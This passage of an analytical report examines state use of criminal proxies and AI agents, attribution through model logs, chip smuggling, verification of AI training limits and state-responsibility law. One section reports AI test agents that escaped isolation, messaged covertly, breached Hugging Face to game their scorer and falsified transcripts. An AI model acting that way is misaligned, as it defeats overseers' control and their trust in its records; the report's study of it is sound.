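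A sponsor that replaces criminals with AI agents would also leave fewer witnesses. An operation run by three officers and a few hundred AI agents would produce fewer of the payments and messages that exposed the Yahoo hackers and i-Soon, and possibly nobody outside the service would know about it.

A government can still blame criminals for an attack they carry out on its behalf, but not for one run by AI agents on a ministry's own servers. AI makes that excuse more credible, because an ordinary gang could now plausibly manage a difficult attack. States may also keep buying access from criminals. The ShinyHunters affiliates searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access codes, and an intelligence service could use the resulting stock of entry points without ever giving the sellers an order.

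No published case shows a government dropping its criminal proxies because it had AI. The most likely change is that proxies will do less hired hacking and supply more access, infrastructure and cover. Governments may also have more proxies to choose from, since they could give AI tools to loyal volunteers who can't hack. A shift from hiring hackers to buying services would make investigators' work harder, because a purchase reveals much less about a government's control over a group than an assignment does.

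### What a model's developer can see

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer receives every instruction a user sends and every answer the model gives. A victim sees only what happens in its own network, while the developer may also see the hacker's planning, the other victims and what the hacker writes about them.

Such records can even show whom a user works for. The best example concerns propaganda in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to run a local radio station's output and to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also prepared talking points for Russian House, a cultural centre that Russia uses for political influence. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Anthropic says came under SVR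 control in late 2023. It did not make this link from the logs alone. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, had sent Anthropic a tip and independently confirmed the identities of those involved.

In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government had directed the work. If a state had ordered some of the articles by telephone, Claude's logs would not have shown it.

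The account used in an attack may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Programs use an API key, a kind of password, to send requests to a hosted model, and the developer bills the key's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the legitimate owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the account name pointed to the victim of a theft, which is a false flag even if the thief only wanted free computing.

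The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of its use when someone else runs it. According to The Hacker News, Google suspects that UNC6508, a group linked to China, set up such a model in cloud accounts it had broken into, which would keep its requests away from any AI company's monitoring. The cloud provider might still have records of the hijacked accounts, but not necessarily of what the hackers asked the model to do.

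Attackers who avoid the developer's logs may still create records of their own. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept files on the systems it had explored, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that operators could stop and resume. Any agent that works for days needs such notes, and Dream's archive shows that outsiders sometimes find the attackers' files. Trend Micro, a security company, drew on leaked conversations for its account of an AI-assisted campaign that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between late December 2025 and early January 2026. People give agents instructions in plain language, so a leaked conversation may reveal purposes that malware never would, though investigators can't count on finding one.

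### Chinese models

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese cyber-attacks harder to detect and punish. Hackers like Chinese models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind these models don't report criminal use, so the authorities lose a source of warnings. Lee cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after delegating reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models.

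TeamT5's finding also counts against part of the argument, because TeamT5 had identified the groups it was watching as state-affiliated without any help from DeepSeek. American agencies likewise traced QTFY through its servers and its users' mistakes. Investigators have only recently begun using model logs for attribution, and without the logs they would have to rely on the evidence they used before, though they now face more attacks.

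For tracing an attack, where a model runs matters more than which country it comes from. If a hacker uses a Chinese company's online service, that company may hold the same kinds of records as Anthropic, but foreign investigators would have to seek them in the country that may have sponsored the attack. If the hacker downloads an open-weight model, the developer has no records of its use to hand over, whether the model is Chinese or American. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for services hosted in the sponsor's territory. An agreement to share logs could help with those services if the sponsor complied, but would do little about downloaded models.

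Chinese services have also exposed their own users. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One request contained surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking, and the user was probably affiliated with China's military (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). It would be unwise to rely on similar exposures now that Anthropic has published its findings.

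Some Chinese hackers evidently accept the risk that an American company will log their activity, since the state-sponsored group of 2025 and the Changsha students both used Claude. But Anthropic can only report on hackers who use its models, and it can't count those who stopped. If open-weight models become good enough for most attacks, sponsors who want to avoid being traced will have little reason to use anything else, and more of the hackers American companies catch will be careless ones.

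### An attack no one ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without any person telling them to. OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

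Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw involved could not be exploited. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and then used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was working with it under contract.

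Between 10 and 13 July the agents found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) at first said the agents' aim was to get the test's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

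Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but that it did not know which model was involved or whether it was hosted or open-weight. It had reported the matter to the police. It had also tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, to help reconstruct the attack, which American AI agents had carried out. Open-weight models can therefore help investigators, although an attacker's use of one may deprive them of logs.

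OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity. By 20 July they had stopped the test and begun to examine an account at another company where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account, and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

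OpenAI and Hugging Face had collected their evidence separately, which made the match convincing. Someone could have planted OpenAI's server name in Hugging Face's records, but would have had much more trouble planting matching stolen credentials in an account that OpenAI's agents were using. OpenAI could then confirm what had happened from the agents' own records. Hugging Face had the server name, but on 16 July it still did not know who was responsible. The attribution was completed five days after Hugging Face went public, and it depended on a suspect that was willing to search its own systems, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out.

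OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. They decided not to stop the test. A government laboratory could make the same mistake and later deny an attack in good faith, because nobody there had understood what its agents were doing.

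### "The agents did it"

Suppose B traces the attack on its power company to computers that A's defence ministry owns. A could no longer credibly blame criminals, but it could admit that the agents were its own and say they had escaped from a test. After July 2026, B could not dismiss that explanation as science fiction. A would be accepting the technical evidence and disputing only the intention, and the best evidence of intention, the agents' instructions, is in A's files.

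The excuse would require A to admit that it had lost control of dangerous software, and B would ask for compensation. A might also reveal a program that it should have declared. These drawbacks make the excuse unattractive for minor spying, but A might accept them to avoid retaliation for a blackout.

A sponsor and its proxy can each claim that they never ordered an attack. An officer might ask a gang to spy on a power company, and the gang's agents might shut the company down while trying to get in. The officer could then blame the gang, the gang could blame its software, and both might be telling the truth. Many of the operators that Anthropic studied gave their agents only general goals and left the details to them. A sponsor who wanted an attack could do much the same, by giving poorly contained agents a vague task and a target they were likely to attack.

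B could test A's claim of an accident against what the agents did. OpenAI's agents attacked a site that plausibly held material about their test, but a power company would be unlikely to hold such material. B could also look for human decisions. In the deliberate campaigns that Anthropic described, people still helped choose targets, review results and decide how to profit from them. If the agents sent B's data to someone who read it and asked for more, A's claim would be much harder to believe.

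A could also let outsiders examine its records. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues six days on its premises and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, although it could remove non-public information from their published report. A defence ministry would be far more reluctant, even if innocent, because the transcripts would reveal what its agents could do. The records might not be fully reliable. OpenAI's agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and had found a way to make it appear that they had run a different command. The agents had falsified some part of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale.

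## Whether prohibited AI development could be hidden behind a private network

Because a secret training run has no victim to report it, B would have to look for what training requires, mainly chips and electricity. If a private company owned the chips and paid the electricity bill, B would also have to find out whom the company was working for.

### The size of a banned training run

Suppose the treaty bans undeclared runs above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 American executive order. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies have bought in large numbers, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so a sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic.

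A cluster of 25,000 such chips would do 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 50,000 chips the run would take 58 days. With 2,500 it would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. The example run would therefore need about 30 megawatts continuously for almost four months.

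A site that draws 30 megawatts is hard to hide, but B could easily mistake it for a data centre doing other work, because a satellite would show just another large building with cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and that more than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI.

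A could also divide the run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres and think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. If A divided the 25,000-chip run in the same way, each site would have 1,250 chips and draw about 1.5 megawatts. If the split made the run 30 per cent longer, it would take about 150 days instead of 116. When they wrote, most of the evidence for training across distant sites came from small experiments, although Google had already trained one of its largest models in more than one data centre.

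A network of front companies would be well suited to splitting a training run. Twenty firms could each rent space for 1,250 chips, and none of them alone would have enough compute to break the treaty.

### What criminals and front companies could contribute

A criminal gang is very unlikely to train such a model for itself. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, lists H100 smuggling cases in which the chips cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. At that price, 25,000 of them would cost $625 million, about twice what Evil Corp extorted from all its victims. Renting would be cheaper, since the run needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But the gang would need a cloud company willing to rent it a huge cluster for four months, engineers who had run one before, and money for failed attempts.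 It would also have little reason to train a model, since anyone can download an open-weight one and many criminals steal access to better ones.

A state that can run a frontier AI project already has the money and engineers, but it might still want a private group's help to get around other countries' controls or to hide its own involvement.

Smuggled chips are the most plausible thing for a private network to contribute, because such networks already supply them in bulk. A false identity is almost as easy to get. In a US case from March 2026, one defendant allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if a front company had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. A ministry hiding prohibited AI development might instead want a private firm's name on the lease of a real data centre.

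Criminals are less likely to provide the hosting. No published case shows a "bulletproof" host such as Media Land running thousands of linked AI chips. An ordinary cloud company in a third country would be a better host, and it might not know who its real customer was.

Money matters only to a state that is poor or under heavy sanctions. North Korea's hackers stole about $3 billion, enough to buy the chips in the example almost five times over. But those hackers are part of the state, so a training run they funded would involve no private group.

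A gang could also steal a finished model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The state would then not need a training run, and such gangs already break into companies.

### Chip smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling them breaks American law but does not violate any AI agreement, and selling them inside China is legal. The smuggling trade still shows how many chips private networks can move before a government catches them.

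Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the compute that one H100 provides, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. The estimate is based on indictments and journalists' investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and compares the result with reporting on dealers inside China.

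Two other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement provides less support than three independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters catch between 10 and 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

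Even the low estimate of 290,000 is more than eleven times what the example run needs, although those chips went to many buyers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves rented compute out of its smuggling figures because renting is generally legal.

The largest prosecution began in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and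 associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, and its chief executive called the company a victim of the deception. The defendants are presumed innocent.

Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the mix of chips was the same throughout, those few weeks of shipments contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the example run.

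Prosecutors also allege that in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China, the group set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to count. The group allegedly used some of the same replicas to prepare for a US Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded those preparations. Treaty inspectors who only counted boxes could be fooled in the same way, but they would do better if they switched on a random sample of the machines.

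Other cases are smaller. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes a Tampa company, named like a real estate agency, that exported 400 older Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped its next shipment. A Texas company allegedly moved or tried to move chips worth $160 million, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of them as having reached China, based on a plea deal. In a second case involving Supermicro servers, prosecutors charged three people with planning to send them to China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it.

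In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian reseller accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China. His company received more than $176 million from two shipping firms in Malaysia within ten months, according to the indictment as reported by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Financial investigators could look for similar payments elsewhere as a clue to smuggling, since shipping firms do not normally buy large numbers of AI servers.

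### Whether the Chinese state is involved

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese state bodies want these chips and sometimes get them. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. Lui is charged with export violations, smuggling and money laundering, so prosecutors can win without proving who the final buyer was.

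In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) studied more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found 374 organisations in the trade, including military units, defence universities, state-owned companies and shell companies. According to The Wire China, military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, a period that began before the controls. The Wire China noted in another article on military purchases that a procurement award names the winning bidder but does not show that the goods arrived. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works from trade and company records, lists direct purchases by universities and research institutes among the likely routes.

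The newest case has the closest alleged link to the Chinese military. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the Supermicro-related indictment. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted technology on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports allegations that Shao used his own companies to hide who was buying, and that some of the chips went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

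Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

On the public evidence, the smugglers are suppliers rather than proxies. None of this evidence shows that a Chinese official directed a smuggling network. A military academy that buys chips from a reseller is a customer, and the reseller may sell to anyone who pays. Beijing's failure to stop the trade is weaker evidence of a proxy relationship than Moscow's failure to arrest ransomware gangs, because China has no duty to enforce American export law.

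The evidence is about China because the United States restricts exports to China. An American government that wanted to hide a training run would not need smugglers. It could place the work with a domestic cloud company under a classified contract, and Chinese inspectors would have to find it among hundreds of legitimate private data centres.

### The A.Q. Khan network

The closest precedent is the nuclear trading network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a design for a nuclear weapon. The network relied on traders and engineers in several countries, a base in Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts.

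Western intelligence services were already watching Khan's network in October 2003, when officials diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and let foreign experts see what it had bought. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's authority. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. Pakistan denied any official role and did not let foreign investigators question Khan, who later withdrew his confession.

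Sceptics doubt that the scientist A. Q. Khan could have taken whole centrifuges out of one of Pakistan's best-guarded programmes without the army's help. But once he had accepted the blame, other governments could not easily show what his superiors had known. A state whose chips or model weights turned up in someone else's banned project could likewise blame a rogue insider.

The precedent also helps B, because the network's customers kept records and could change sides, as one did. The sellers had to ship heavy equipment that intelligence services could track.

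AI chips are harder to recognise as contraband than centrifuge parts, because a company with several thousand of them may only be running a chatbot. The network also traded for more than a decade before the seizure. Its customers needed years to build anything with what they bought, whereas a state that already had its chips could finish the example run in four months.

### Models that need less training

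A compute limit works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that trend holds, after two years the example run would need about 2,800 chips instead of 25,000. Chips also become about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, so with chips two years newer, the run would need about 1.3 megawatts instead of 30.

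The smaller run would total about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold. A would not have to hide it or find a front company, because the treaty would no longer cover it. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more private companies under inspection. The same progress lets those with the most chips train still better models, so small runs matter less if the treaty aims only to control the most capable models of the day.

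If a gang stole a model's weights for A, A would not have to train the model, and B would have no training run to detect. A would still need chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once. The developer might discover the theft and even trace it to a gang, but B would still have to connect the gang to A. Scher and Thiergart expect that protecting weights against the most capable states will take years. None of the hacking cases described earlier involved the theft of a leading model's weights, so this scenario is a forecast based on what gangs can do against other targets.

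Open-weight models create a similar gap without any crime. Anyone who downloads one can train it further for a particular purpose, usually with far less compute than it took to build. A compute threshold on training would miss this. It would also miss abilities gained from extra compute during use, which is possible with reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering.

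### What inspectors and sensors could see

Most proposals for checking a limit on AI training were published in 2024 and 2025. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and describes a way to evade each kind of remote monitoring. More detailed proposals came from Scher and Thiergart; Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025); and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report. Some researchers worked on more than one of these, so the agreement among them is not entirely independent.

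Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about states that cheat on purpose. They assume a government might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks, and they want verification to make a banned run take more than 100 times as long. Baker and colleagues share this concern and want methods that work against "states determined to conceal non-compliance". A check that can withstand a state's best engineers should also withstand a smuggler's. But these researchers concentrate on finding a banned run, and B would still need to know whose it was.

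| Method | What it can show | What changes if the operator is nominally private |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | The front company appears as the lawful owner; smuggled chips do not appear |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present, and perhaps what they are doing | The company can plead commercial secrecy, and the host state can blame the company |
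| Power and satellite monitoring | Large, steady electricity use, heat and construction | Little, because these methods never identify the customer |
| Customs and payment records | Bulk purchases and unusual payments | Shell companies break the trail |
| On-chip records | Where a chip is and what it has computed | Little, as long as nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The purpose of the work and perhaps the real customer | Staff may not know the customer, but may be freer to talk |

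Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check that it was still at its registered location. If 25,000 chips disappeared, inspectors would know that something was wrong before they knew who had taken them. The plan is weakest for the millions of chips already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. A register started today would also miss chips that had already been smuggled.

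Limits on the connections between chips could make it harder to split a prohibited training run among front companies. Under one design, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send a chatbot's answers but too slow for efficient training across many sites. Inspectors would still need access to each site to install and check the limit.

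On-chip records would be the best way to counter a false owner, because a chip's location and activity do not depend on whose name is on the lease. A chip could show roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel greater distances. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's informal account of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that the makers of current chips did not design their security to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. MIRI is not neutral on whether AI needs limits, since it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, but here it is admitting a weakness in its own proposal.

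Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they are the most likely to know who ordered the work. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about the work and how loyal those people are. B could be more likely to get a whistleblower from a private network than from a military laboratory, because a front company's engineers may have no security clearance and can change jobs. A disgruntled employee may have been behind the leak from i-Soon. But a small company that divided its work carefully might employ nobody who knew both what the model was and whom it was for.

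Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion while assuming that training across many small sites will work well and that methods will improve quickly. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, but expect cheats could get round the technical methods until research progresses substantially. Until then, B would have to rely mostly on inspections, informants and its own spies.

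Even perfect detection would not settle when a state is legally responsible for a private firm's actions. The treaty could avoid much of this question by requiring each state to account for every covered chip on its territory, whoever owns it.

### Why states may refuse to be watched

States might reject these checks even if they worked, because an inspector who can confirm that A is keeping its promise also learns things A would rather hide. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed such inspections.

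Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, applies this to an imagined agreement much like the one between A and B. Inspectors checking that a run stayed below the threshold might examine how A's chips are connected and how busy they are. From this they could also infer how quickly A can assemble compute in a crisis and which sites do secret work. A would respond by restricting access. B's politicians would cite the resulting uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would make A more afraid of spying. Better AI makes both sides' problems worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

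Private operators give A another reason to refuse inspections. A genuine AI company has trade secrets and may reasonably fear that B's inspectors will pass them to its competitors in B. A front company could make the same complaint, and B could not easily tell the two apart. Daley calls a run spread across firms or countries "an accounting and attribution problem" and thinks a real agreement would need help from the other states where the chips are.

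One proposal is monitoring that would reveal whether a run complies and as little else as possible, and would let the inspected side check what the monitors recorded. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a hostile state. The proposal also assumes that both governments prefer advance warning to surprise. A government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept it.

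Daley also warns that finding a banned run after A has trained and copied the model gives B "information, not a warning". In the example, if B took 30 days to notice the run and 60 more to negotiate a visit, inspectors would arrive with 26 days of training left. With 50,000 chips, the run would have ended a month earlier. If the operator were a private company, it could also ask a local court to block the visit, and A could truthfully say it was waiting for the court to rule.

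## When international law holds a state responsible for a private group

If state A attacks through a gang, or trains a banned model through a front company, state B can hold A legally responsible by showing either that the group's conduct counts as A's own or that A breached a duty of its own.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out most of the rules in its Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow and accept it. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

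Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. If A ordered human hackers to attack B, the attack would be A's act, but it would not breach the AI treaty. B would have to rely on an older rule, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Several governments think an attack on critical infrastructure could break that rule, according to the Chatham House study of cyber proxies in the Ukraine war, but states disagree about how other rules, such as respect for sovereignty, apply to hacking.

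### Four ways a group's conduct becomes the state's

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* covers state organs, which include any part of central or local government. A body can be a state organ under national law or in fact. According to the commentary, a state cannot escape responsibility by denying official status to a body that acts as one of its organs. Russia's GRU, Israel's Unit 8200 and the hacking units of China's army are all state organs. If the GRU's Unit 74455 released NotPetya, Russia is responsible even if nobody in the Kremlin approved it, because Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority.

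The same rule would probably cover AI agents that escaped from a test at A's defence ministry. Article 23 excuses a state for unforeseen events beyond its control (force majeure), but not if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation. A's ministry built the agents and failed to contain them, so A probably could not use this excuse.

Article 5 covers private bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales do not. The state doesn't have to direct each act, but a general legal permission is not enough. American companies allowed to attack foreign criminal networks under Donald Trump's August 2026 memorandum are a possible cyber example. If a court considered such attacks governmental work, the United States would be responsible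 for them even when a company exceeded its written approval. Gangs that Russia merely tolerates fall outside Article 5 because no law gives them any authority.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, and the legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues each is a separate standard. A government that hires a security company to install malware on a particular computer has given an instruction. If the American charges over the Yahoo breach are true, the FSB officers who gave Karim Baratov the names of accounts to break into also gave instructions. Alexsey Belan's spam campaign is different, because nobody claims the officers ordered it and the Commission excludes conduct that clearly goes beyond the mission. i-Soon's speculative break-ins would probably not count as China's acts either, even if a ministry later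 bought the data.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. The leading case concerns the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. Praise alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections, but Chatham House considers this unlikely to meet the test. A paper in the Cyber Policy Portal suggests that acquiescence might be enough, but the Commission requires adoption to be clear and unequivocal. A government that uses proxies for deniability is unlikely to adopt their conduct so openly.

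Unless a state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee, it is responsible for private conduct only under these rules, according to a passage of the commentary reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute.

### Effective control and overall control

Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. The stricter test comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, rebels who fought the Nicaraguan government in the 1980s. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the main contra force, but it did not attribute the rebels' killings and kidnappings to the United States. On the evidence the judges had, even choosing the rebels' targets and planning their campaign would not have been enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective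 control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

The judges also considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect an organ of the American state. The judges found that they did not, partly because the rebels had kept fighting after American military aid stopped in 1984. A ransomware gang that supports itself with ransoms is even less dependent on a state.

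The United States still had to answer for its own conduct, including giving the rebels a CIA manual that advised hiring "professional criminals" for "specific selective 'jobs'". But any crimes those people committed would not automatically have counted as acts of the United States.

In 1999 the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces acted for Yugoslavia. They required "overall control", which means that the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as paying or equipping it, but doesn't have to order each operation.

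Many calls for a looser rule on attributing hackers' acts to states rely on the Tadić judgment, but its looser test applies only to armed forces, militias and similar groups. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest of the tribunal's rulings, reproduces the passage. For an individual or "a group that is not militarily organised", the judges required specific instructions for the act or the state's public approval afterwards. Evil Corp had a clearer hierarchy than most gangs, but it was a family business and would be hard to describe as a militia.

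The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and their forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that the massacre was genocide but applied the effective control test and did not attribute it to Serbia. It declined to use the Tadić test of overall control because the tribunal had devised it for a different question and because it would extend state responsibility too far. Chatham House reports that overall control is still generally considered sufficient for groups fighting in an armed conflict. Outside war, B should expect the effective control test to apply.

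### Four versions of the gang in state A

The table applies both tests to the gang that blacked out B's power company. In each version the gang is organised like an ordinary criminal group.

| Version | What A did | Is the attack A's act? | What else A may answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | An officer told the gang to shut down the power company | Yes, because specific instructions are enough under either judgment | Nothing further is needed |
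| Paid | An intelligence service gave the gang money and tools and suggested kinds of targets | No under effective control; under overall control, only if the gang resembled a militia and A helped to plan its operations | The support itself, if giving it broke a rule |
| Protected | Officers warned the gang of investigations and blocked prosecutions | No under either test | The officers' own acts, and failure to stop the gang |
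| Ignored | Police received reports about the gang and did nothing | No under either test | Failure to stop the gang, if A knew enough and could have acted |

The difference between "ordered" and "paid" may depend on one message. If the officer says "hit the energy sector" and the gang picks the company, B has evidence of a suggestion, which Chatham House thinks would not meet the threshold. If the officer names the company, B has evidence of an instruction. The GRU's alleged dealings with CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn are close to the line between the two.

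Control could also matter after a state gives an instruction. Suppose an officer orders the gang to spy on the power company, and the gang's AI agents shut the company down by mistake. The Commission would ask whether the shutdown was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. An accident during the ordered break-in looks incidental, but a ransom demand that the gang added for its own profit probably doesn't.

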